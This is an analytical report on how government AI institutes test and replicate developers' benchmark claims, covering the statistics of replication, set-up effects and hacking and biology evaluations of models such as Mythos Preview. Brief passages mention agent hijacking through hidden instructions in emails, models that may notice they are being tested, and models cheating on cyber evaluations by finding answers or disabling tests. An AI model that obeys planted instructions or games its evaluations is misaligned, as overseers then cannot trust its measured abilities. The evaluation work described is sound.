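Private benchmarks make CAISI's results hard for anyone else to check. DeepSeek cannot rerun PortBench, look for broken tasks or find out where its model went wrong. As of May, CAISI had published only a short description of the benchmark and promised a fuller one. Outsiders therefore have to trust CAISI's results much as they have to trust those in a developer's system card. However, V4 Pro fell behind by a similar margin on ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI did not write, so the lag does not depend on PortBench alone.

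CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers but tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so its private tasks passed through computers it did not control. There is no sign that either company trained on the tasks, but a benchmark becomes a little less private each time a tester uses it this way.

The choice of tests is a more serious problem. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one current benchmark each. If the same weights are applied to the nine benchmarks in the table, the three on which V4 Pro lagged most make up half of the total, and the three mathematics benchmarks make up a fifth. More mathematics and science in the suite would have put V4 Pro much closer to Opus 4.6, and more hacking would have put it further behind. The margin of ± 28 points reflects little of this effect, because it was presumably calculated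 for a fixed set of tests.

CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks based on their results. This is an important protection, because otherwise a tester could run 20 benchmarks and publish the nine that made a foreign model look worst. But CAISI could still have unintentionally chosen a suite that favoured American models.

Outsiders also have to take most of the commitment on trust. CAISI had already described five of the nine benchmarks in a September 2025 report, long before V4 Pro existed. V4 Pro did fairly well against Opus 4.6 on those five, with only a small deficit on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI described the other four, including the three on which V4 Pro lagged most, in the new report. This suggests that CAISI added them to the suite later, at least in their current form. A dated public list of benchmarks would show when each was added.

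CAISI was more selective in its presentation. One chart compares DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks with benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which, according to the caption, V4 Pro lags. The chart exaggerates the contrast, although the overall score uses the whole suite.

The cost comparison raises similar questions. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. It chose GPT-5.4 mini by excluding American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. This ruled out expensive models such as Opus 4.6, which many customers might see as V4 Pro's real competitors. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

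V4 Pro's price advantage probably looked smaller beside a cheap rival than it would have beside the leading American models. Even so, CAISI listed the model's cost efficiency among its key findings. It could have left the comparison out if it had wanted only to disparage a Chinese model.

### GLM-5.2 and the claims that nobody made

CAISI compared its findings with the developer's claims more systematically in its next long report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July. The report covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Each of the report's four main sections opens with a summary that presents CAISI's findings alongside Z.ai's self-reported results.

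Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. It disagreed about the comparison with Claude, because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test. Z.ai had again relied on public tests. This time, though, CAISI also found a gap when it ran a public test, SWE-bench Verified, on which GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 per cent.

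CAISI recorded that the developer had not reported any benchmark results for hacking ability, agent security or safeguards. For these three of the four subjects, which are the ones that matter most for safety, CAISI was therefore providing new evidence instead of checking a claim.

The new evidence was mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that required developing working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. It did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent carries them out. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded.

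CAISI had also tightened its preliminary checks. It reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026. It did this partly to check that compression had not made the model worse, because it had used a compressed version of the weights, which appears to be the version Z.ai runs for its own customers. It also used a prompt that Z.ai had published for mathematics questions. Without that prompt, scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5 to 10 per cent lower, so an institute that ignored it could have wrongly reported a failed replication.

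Since May, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst benchmarks, from the suite and added ExploitBench, a public benchmark on which models develop attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Such changes are normal, because old tests become too easy and new ones appear, but they make it harder to compare overall scores across reports.

### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

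Two weeks later the institutes tested a model whose weights they could not yet download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July.

According to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, Moonshot's own benchmarks placed K3 behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 but ahead of every other system it had tested. The private testing company Artificial Analysis largely confirmed this. The government institutes tested only hacking, where K3 was much weaker. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76 per cent for the leading American models, which the institutes did not name. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32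 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

These results are compatible with Moonshot's because they come from a different kind of test. A model can be close to the frontier in general office work and programming but far behind in hacking. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot might have trained K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. In that case, K3 would have had few examples of hacking to learn from. This is speculation, but it shows how a developer's general benchmarks could give a misleading picture of a specific danger.

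The Kimi test was much narrower than the other two. UK AISI and CAISI said they ran only a selection of hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. GLM-5.2's score on that benchmark was 21.4 per cent in CAISI's July report and 24 per cent in the joint one, a difference that could come from chance or a small change in settings.

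Moonshot later published the weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported. From then on, any institute with enough computing power could run the full range of tests without asking the company. It could also be sure it was testing the released model, and could remove any filters without the company's help.

Providers also cannot change or retire open weights that people have already downloaded, as UK AISI points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI tested a preview of V4 Pro that DeepSeek has since replaced. The official version came out in August with much better agentic abilities, according to a copy of DeepSeek's description in Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. If the preview had been a closed model, DeepSeek could have withdrawn it and made CAISI's rerun impossible to repeat. Anyone who has the preview's weights, a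 download of about 865 gigabytes, can still run GPQA-Diamond and compare the result with both published scores.

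## When does a different score mean that a result has failed to replicate?

CAISI matched DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score for V4 Pro almost exactly, but its score on SWE-bench Verified was about seven points lower than DeepSeek's. Two testers can run the same benchmark on the same model, report their results honestly and still publish different scores. A gap counts against the developer only if neither chance nor a difference in set-up can explain it.

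### Chance

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Testers can set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero. Even then, answers vary a little, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the international network of government AI institutes. One cause is that providers process requests in batches.

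The choice of questions also involves luck. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and V4 Pro answered 179 of them correctly in CAISI's run, or 90.4 per cent. If those questions are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error of the score is

√(0.904 × 0.096 / 198) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1 points, which is the margin that CAISI gives. A gap of two points amounts to four questions and is smaller than one standard error. If the other tester's score has a similar error, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. Two equally able models, each tested on its own sample of 198 questions, would then differ by more than 3 points about a third of the time.

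In a rerun, however, both testers use the same questions. An unusually easy set raises both scores, so it cannot explain a gap between them. Comparing the runs question by question removes the effect of how easy or hard the set happens to be.

Suppose a developer's run gets 179 questions right and an institute's gets 171, a gap of four percentage points. If the scores are treated as totals from separate samples, the p-value is about 0.21, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 21 per cent of the time. But suppose the two runs disagreed on only ten questions, and the developer's run was right on nine of them. That is like getting nine heads in ten coin tosses, and the p-value falls to about 0.02. If they disagreed on 40 questions instead, and the developer's run was right on 24 of them, the p-value would be about 0.27. An institute needs the developer's result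 on every question, as well as the total, to make this comparison.

Chance affects scores on long tasks for AI agents much more because testers can run only a few attempts. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at their simulated network attack. If a developer reports 3 successes in 10 attempts and an institute gets 6 in 10, the institute's rate is twice as high, but Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.37 for a split at least this uneven if the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. If the institute got 8 successes, the probability would still be about 0.07. It would need 9 to get below the customary threshold of 0.05.

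A high p-value does not show that two results agree. If the developer records 3 successes in 10 attempts and the institute records 6 in 10, the institute's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 percentage points below the developer's to 60 points above it. With 100 attempts each, 30 successes against 60 would leave almost no doubt that the rates differed.

### What happened when institutes ran the same tests

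Differences in set-up can change a score much more than these chance effects do, as the institutes found when they tested the same models together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is a group of ten governments and government bodies, including the UK, the US and the EU. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has run three joint exercises.

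The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot in October and November 2024 in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each institute gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The model scored 96.4 per cent in the US institute's test, 94.8 in UK AISI's and 89.9 in Singapore's.

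The three teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the software that extracted the final answer from each response. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. The remaining gap of 1.6 points between the British and American scores is about two standard errors of the difference, so it is borderline whether chance explains it.

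The teams looked for errors because their scores differed. If Singapore's faulty set-up had produced 96 per cent, they might never have found the fault. An institute that debugs its code only when it disagrees with a developer will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. To avoid this, it has to check matching results as carefully as conflicting ones.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately used different prompts. UK AISI and Singapore gave basic instructions and got scores of 73.3 and 77.5. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving its instructions and got 82.7. The gap between the American and British scores is almost 19 standard errors, so chance cannot explain it, but each score was accurate for the prompt used.

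The next exercise, in February 2025, examined whether results change with the language of the test. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The network turned to testing agents in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests, neither of which involved the US centre. In the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the models and the other institutes marked the transcripts in their own languages, so these tests mainly compared graders.

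In the hacking tests, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, identified only as "Model E" and "Model F", on two sets of capture-the-flag exercises: Cybench, which has 40 tasks, and the easier Intercode, which has 79. The institutes shared a baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then varied one setting at a time. The main results are not broken down by institute, so they do not show how closely the baselines agreed. The 2024 pilot therefore remains the network's clearest evidence on that point. The hacking tests are more useful for separating the effects of individual settings.

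### Which settings change the score?

GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without Z.ai's recommended mathematics prompt. The prompt only tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level in a fixed format. CAISI does not explain the gain, but the fixed format may make the final answer easier for the grading software to find.

A more elaborate prompt can also lower a score. In the network's hacking tests, Model E's success rate on Intercode fell from 67.5 to 62 per cent when the prompt included extra instructions to reason step by step. The drop may be partly chance, since a statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect of prompts.

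Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average Intercode score by about 39 per cent. Model F's score barely changed, probably because its other settings already excluded unlikely words. (Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their closing summary.) Two testers who both used a temperature of 1.15 might therefore agree with each other while badly underestimating Model E.

CAISI considers its system prompt, scaffold and token budget the likely causes of its low SWE-bench Verified scores. V4 Pro's seven-point deficit is about two and a half times CAISI's standard error of 2.8, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Only runs that change one of the three factors at a time could show how much each contributed.

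Even budgets that look the same may differ, because testers can measure them differently. CAISI allowed 500,000 "weighted" tokens per SWE-bench task, counting the model's output in full, new input at 23 per cent and total input at a further 2 per cent. Another tester might count every token equally, or limit the number of steps instead, as DeepSeek did.

An agent that runs out of tokens might not have done better with more. Model E reached its limit in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the budget to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. It had mostly been repeating itself. However, UK AISI has since found that raising the limit changes both an agent's measured capability and how fast progress appears to be. Newer models make better use of long runs, so a budget that was ample in 2025 may be too small now.

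In the fraud and leakage tests, two language models judged whether an agent had behaved safely. One disagreed with human markers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. A developer and an institute with different judges could report very different rates from identical transcripts, so NAAIMES recommends that testers always use the same graders when comparing results.

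How testers combine repeated attempts matters just as much. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not on others. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt. A tester who reports the average will publish about 30 per cent, while one who counts the task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds will publish about 97 per cent.

**Model version and numerical precision.** A model's name does not fully identify what a tester ran. Checkpoints can differ, and a provider may also shorten the text a model can handle or store its weights with fewer digits to save memory, which is called quantisation. CAISI ran a quantised version of GLM-5.2 that used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Its rerun of GPQA-Diamond would have revealed a large drop in score from this but, given the standard error, could easily have missed a loss of two points.

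A rerun reproduces any faults in the original test, and some Intercode tasks were faulty. An automated search found signs of problems with the test environment, such as missing files, in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. One prompt directed the agents to "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

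Success on a test shows that a model has an ability, but failure may only reflect a poor prompt, a weak scaffold or too few tokens. The model might also have recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently. This makes it hard for developers to show that a model is *not* dangerous.

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a hacking task in all ten attempts. Chance alone leaves considerable doubt about the model's true success rate, because a model that succeeds 26 per cent of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one case in 20. If an institute repeats the test and also sees ten failures, the plausible upper limit on that rate falls from 26 to about 14 per cent. Even a 5 per cent success rate would give a persistent attacker about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, if the attempts are independent.

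More attempts would reduce that uncertainty, but only for the set-up that both testers used. An institute that copies the developer's weak scaffold will also get a low score. This confirms that the developer reported the test accurately, but not that the model lacks the ability. To challenge that broader claim, the institute has to try harder than the developer did to elicit the ability.

Whether a different score refutes a developer's claim depends on the claim and on whether the score is higher or lower. If a developer claims that a model cannot do a dangerous task, a higher score from an institute shows that the claim is false, provided the success is genuine. If the institute scores lower, the developer's result remains the better guide to the danger, unless that result was inflated. When a developer claims that a model is capable, a lower score may refute the claim, but only after the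 institute has ruled out poor elicitation.

High scores can also be misleading, because a model may find the answers online or disable the tests that its code is supposed to pass. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore need to read the transcripts of successes as well as failures.

Testers can also inflate a score themselves by adjusting the prompt until the model does well on the questions that count. To prevent this, NAAIMES advises them to keep 20 to 30 per cent of the questions for the final score and use most of the others for tuning. Scoring fewer questions makes the result less precise. On GPQA-Diamond, this split would leave about 40 to 60 questions for the final score. With 50 questions, the standard error of a 90 per cent score is about 4 points, twice that of the full set.

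A developer can make a negative claim more convincing by showing that extra effort no longer helps. Seah and colleagues did this for token budgets by recording how many tokens each successful attempt used and calculating how many of those successes would have fitted within smaller budgets. Both models' success rates levelled off before 1 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have added little. If the rates had still been rising at the limit, that would have undermined any claim that the models had reached their ceiling. The plateau is evidence only about token budgets, because a better scaffold might have produced a different curve.

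### How many runs are enough?

Repeating an evaluation reduces the effect of chance, but each repetition helps less than the one before. In the network's hacking tests, uncertainty about the average score across a whole benchmark fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, so ten attempts were not much better than five. But ten attempts are still very few for a single long task, where there are no other tasks to average over.

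UK AISI has released optstop, a free tool that determines during an evaluation when to stop. Pilditch, in *Knowing When to Stop*, treats the evaluation as a measurement that continues where uncertainty remains high. The tool estimates a probable range for the model's success rate on each task and on a whole group of tasks. It stops sampling when that range is narrow enough or when further runs no longer change it. If neither happens, the evaluation uses its full planned budget.

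UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes trials on public benchmarks with three types of scoring and three levels of model performance. In the example in *Knowing When to Stop*, an evaluation had 200 questions with ten repetitions of each, or 2,000 planned runs. The tool cut this by between 57 and 97 per cent, to between 860 and 60 runs, without changing the overall conclusions.

The savings would be smaller in a test with only ten long attempts, because there are few runs to cut. Stopping early is also most dangerous in such tests, because one rare success may be the most important result. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent.

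Stopping this way is safer than letting testers watch the scores and stop when they like the result, because the rules depend on the uncertainty and not on whether the score is good or bad. For replication, though, the second stopping rule needs care, because a range can stop changing while it is still too wide to show whether two scores agree. The tool also deals only with random error, so if the prompt is poor, an institute will get a precise estimate of the wrong number with less testing.

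### Deciding before the test

The guide from the NAAIMES network recommends preregistration, which means writing and approving the experiment plan and a draft report before work on the model begins. It also advises testers to compare their early results with the developer's and investigate "substantial discrepancies". But it does not define "substantial" or cover how to interpret results. The guide only partly covers agents, which are the network's next priority according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

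An institute can define a failed replication in advance by fixing the settings, the tolerated difference and the number of runs before it sees any results. The settings include the model version, prompt, scaffold, budget and grader, and for a rerun they should match the developer's. The tolerated difference is the largest difference between the two scores that would leave the developer's conclusion intact. If the developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the institute only needs to limit how far its score can rise above the developer's.

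The smaller the tolerated difference, the more attempts each tester needs. For a task that the model solves about half the time, ten attempts by each tester determine the difference between their success rates only to within about 44 percentage points either way. Narrowing this to 20 points takes about 48 attempts each, and narrowing it to 10 points takes about 190. If the institute cannot make that many attempts, it should say in advance that the test can detect only large differences.

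After the test, the institute calculates the range of differences that are plausible given the data. If the whole range lies within the tolerated difference, the result has replicated. If the whole range lies outside it, the result has failed to replicate, provided the settings matched. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

By this standard, even CAISI's close match on GPQA-Diamond, where its score was 0.3 points above DeepSeek's, counts as a replication only if the tolerance is wide enough. If both scores have a standard error of 2.1 points and are treated as separate samples, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between −5.5 and +6.1 points. The result would then be a replication with a tolerance of seven points but inconclusive with a tolerance of five. Comparing the two sets of answers question by question would probably narrow the range. Without that comparison, an institute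 that chose its tolerance after seeing the scores could decide whether the result counted as a replication.

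## Can the institutes check capability claims about closed models?

For closed models, there is rarely a second score to compare with the developer's, so the question of how large a difference to tolerate seldom arises. The public record contains no clear case of UK AISI or CAISI rerunning a closed-model developer's own test to check the published result. In their published work, both have mostly chosen their own tests. Neither publishes a full list of its tests, so they may have done reruns without reporting them. The nearest public equivalent is a handful of benchmark scores that CAISI recorded for American models while assessing Chinese ones.

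### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes published their first joint tests of closed models in late 2024. One covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and the other covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December.

The US and UK institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on the Claude model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). This let them test more, but neither institute was checking the other's numbers. They did run identical benchmarks that same autumn, but on the open-weight Llama-3.1 405B.

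US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* presents its findings by domain, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. This structure suits a survey of risks better than a check of a developer's claims. The full technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) includes the prompt for the language model that graded US AISI's safeguard tests and explains how the team developed that prompt, which helps others repeat the institute's work.

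Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test and a separate assessment by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The institutes published their own findings on 19 November, four weeks after the launch.

The institutes tested o1's capabilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. These tests overlapped little with the safety claims OpenAI put first. In the introduction to its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) claimed state-of-the-art results on certain benchmarks that measure how well a model avoids giving illicit advice, choosing stereotyped answers and giving in to known jailbreaks. Tests of what o1 could do in a laboratory or on a computer network could not confirm those results.

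The o1 report is also a limited check on the released product. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say they tested "a version of" o1, which leaves open how closely it matched the model customers received. They also devote a chapter to how UK AISI could extend its software tests.

### Mythos Preview and the simulated network

Anthropic made much stronger claims about hacking when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company gave the model to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

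Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench exercises Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts. On CyberGym, a public benchmark in which a model must find known flaws in open-source software, it scored 83 per cent, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also measured how well the model could exploit flaws in an older version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's defences removed.

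UK AISI did not publish a rerun of any of these. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it used its own capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges. The main range was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network that the institutes later used for Kimi K3. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises. No model had solved an exercise at that level before April 2025. It failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial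 equipment.

UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May. The checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Chance could easily explain the difference between 3 and 6 successes in ten attempts. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was more capable. Both checkpoints had the same name, so a reader who knew only that UK AISI had "tested Mythos Preview" could not have told which result applied to the model that Anthropic's partners were using. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes the early snapshot that Anthropic gave outside testers from the April version that went to the Glasswing partners, so the institute's first result may have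 understated the capabilities of the partners' model.

The April result may also be weaker confirmation of the system card than it appears. Anthropic reported there that unnamed outside testers had seen the model complete a simulated attack on a corporate network but fail on an industrial one. Those testers were probably UK AISI, because the two accounts match closely, although Anthropic put the expert's time at over 10 hours. If so, both documents describe the same experiment, and one should not be counted as a replication of the other.

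### Which hacking claims does the evidence support?

UK AISI's results support Anthropic's general claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance in hacking. They also show that the model could carry out a long attack without human help, at least on a small and weakly defended network. The ranges had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so UK AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

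CAISI later produced evidence on a narrower claim. Anthropic's post *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working attacks a "step-change over previous frontier models". On ExploitBench, a test of that skill, CAISI measured scores of 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8. The standard errors are about one point, so Mythos Preview's lead is clear. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the benchmark, so Anthropic did not pick the tasks to suit its model.

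Mythos Preview did not lead in every kind of hacking. On the capture-the-flag set CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 per cent and Mythos Preview 65.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Epoch AI reported that some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. The two models' equal results on The Last Ones, with the April checkpoint, give the sceptics some support. But the ExploitBench scores suggest Mythos Preview was well ahead in the skill Anthropic said worried it most.

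None of these tests checks the claim about thousands of zero-days. UK AISI's ranges are simulated networks, and in ExploitBench the model receives the flaw at the start. To verify the claim, an institute would need Anthropic's full list of findings, the software developers' replies and the reports that turned out to be false alarms. A random sample of the findings would be enough. If 95 out of 100 proved genuine, the standard error would be about two percentage points. Anthropic would also have to disclose how much computing the search used and how much human help the model had, because both affect how far the result applies to an attacker with fewer resources.

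CyberGym would be a better candidate for a true rerun. The tasks are public, Anthropic described its settings, and the model attempted each of the 1,507 tasks once. With that many tasks, the standard error of an 83 per cent score is about one percentage point, so a rerun could detect a fairly small discrepancy. The institute would need the same model snapshot and Anthropic's scaffold.

An institute that reran the Firefox test would need more than the total score. Anthropic gave the model 50 different starting points and five attempts at each. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed. The model did better than its predecessors even without those two flaws, but the 250 attempts were much less varied than one would expect from their number. An institute could have learned this only from the logs or from Anthropic's disclosure.

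The institute's own tests have a different weakness. They are becoming too easy for the best models. UK AISI had six hacking tasks that it thought would take an expert at least eight hours, and the newer Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If a developer claimed that its next model was twice as capable, the institute could not use these tasks to check the claim.

### How close are CAISI's scores to the developers' own?

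CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes results for several American models on public benchmarks. These tests nearly repeat the developers' own, with the same questions but different settings. However, CAISI included the American models only for comparison with GLM-5.2, and it checked its findings only against Z.ai's claims.

The comparison below uses Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, gives both models' SWE-bench Verified scores. The GPQA-Diamond score for Opus 4.6 comes from R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. CAISI's scores for Opus 4.6 come from its DeepSeek evaluation. All figures are percentages, and the margins are standard errors.

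| Model | Benchmark | Anthropic | CAISI | CAISI's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | GPQA-Diamond | 94.6 | 92.9 ± 1.8 | system-level safeguards off |
| Mythos Preview | SWE-bench Verified | 93.9 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | standard agent, 500,000 weighted tokens |
| Opus 4.6 | GPQA-Diamond | 91.3 | 91 | multiple choice, no tools |
| Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.8 | 79 | standard agent, fixed token budget |

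On GPQA-Diamond, the gap for Mythos Preview is about three questions out of 198, which is less than one standard error. On SWE-bench Verified, it is about three times CAISI's standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance and more likely due to the settings. According to *Section 6*, from the same set of notes on the system card, Anthropic's standard configuration used the maximum reasoning effort and up to a million tokens of context, and averaged results over five trials. CAISI used a simple agent with a smaller budget.

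The shortfall in CAISI's SWE-bench scores varies too much for a fixed correction. It was about two points for Opus 4.6, four for Mythos Preview and seven for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI also scored Opus 4.8 at 90.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond and 87.1 on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5.5 at 95.5 and 81.0. If either model's developer published a SWE-bench figure a few points higher, that alone would not show that the developer had exaggerated.

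The near-reruns give no sign that Anthropic inflated these scores. They do not rule out that the model had seen some of the questions in training, because that would have raised its scores in CAISI's run too. On the private PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80.1 per cent, far above Opus 4.8's 60.7 but only two points above GPT-5.5. On the public SWE-bench Verified, it led GPT-5.5 by almost nine points. The smaller lead on the private test could mean that prior exposure helped Mythos Preview on the public one, but the two benchmarks also require different skills.

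CAISI could turn these near-reruns into proper reruns with little extra work, since it already has the models and the questions. It would need the developer's checkpoint and settings, and preferably the result for every question. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores before it assessed GLM-5.2, but it has not published a similar check for an American developer. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence about how dangerous a model is, because these benchmarks measure scientific knowledge and programming skill in general.

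### Private tests and trials with people

The claims most relevant to danger often depend on tests that outsiders do not have. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic commissioned a biological design task from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to develop gene therapies. The data are unpublished. Dyno has given the task to 57 people since 2018, and the model's average score put it in the top quarter of them, though it did not beat the best. Dyno, not Anthropic, graded the outputs, but no third party has repeated the test.

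To rerun Dyno's test, an institute would need Dyno's permission, the data, the grading software and the human scores. Anthropic would have to supply the model with the same tools and budget. Other private tests have several owners. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two companies helped write Anthropic's long virology tasks, so Anthropic may not be free to share them.

Choosing the right version of the model to test is another problem. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several versions, including a "helpful-only" version without trained-in safeguards, and published the highest score for each test. This makes sense for finding the upper limit of a dangerous ability, but an institute that receives only the released version could get a lower score even if Anthropic reported everything correctly. On one virology task the model scored 0.81, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic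 regards as notable, so a small drop could put the result below that threshold.

UK AISI avoids these obstacles by writing its own chemistry and biology questions and giving them to both models and human experts. The experts averaged 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology, and UK AISI reports that leading models have far surpassed them in biology. This retests the general claim that models know more than specialists, but it cannot confirm Anthropic's score on a particular test.

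Trials with human participants are even harder to repeat. In one of Anthropic's, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had up to 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for producing a virus. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the protocol fail. Results were as follows:

| Group | Size | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
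| Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, and no group came close. People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But the groups were small and their conditions differed. People using the older Opus 4.5 made fewer errors than those using Opus 4.6, perhaps because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

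An institute could repeat this trial only with new participants, because the original ones have already done the task. It would need Anthropic to provide the instructions, the recruitment criteria, the marking guide and the helpful-only snapshot. Recruiting suitable biologists and grading their work would take much longer than the four days UK AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic used an earlier snapshot for its own human trials because they took so long.

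Regrading would be quicker. Anthropic could give the institute the protocols written by the 28 people in the control, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview groups, with the group names removed. Having new graders score them would show whether the scores depended on who had marked them, but not whether a different group of biologists would have benefited as much.

### A developer's own research speed

Anthropic also claims that Mythos Preview does not speed up the company's research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy, which it describes roughly as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic once supported such claims with a set of research tasks, because a model that failed them was unlikely to transform research. Recent models pass nearly all of the tasks, so the company now relies mainly on its experience of using the model.

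For one part of its argument, Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them than working without AI, and the average answer was about four times. It argues that progress rises by much less than productivity, because experiments also need computing power. The elasticity, *e*, measures how strongly progress responds to productivity. If it is constant, a productivity gain of *u* multiplies the speed of research by *u*^*e*.

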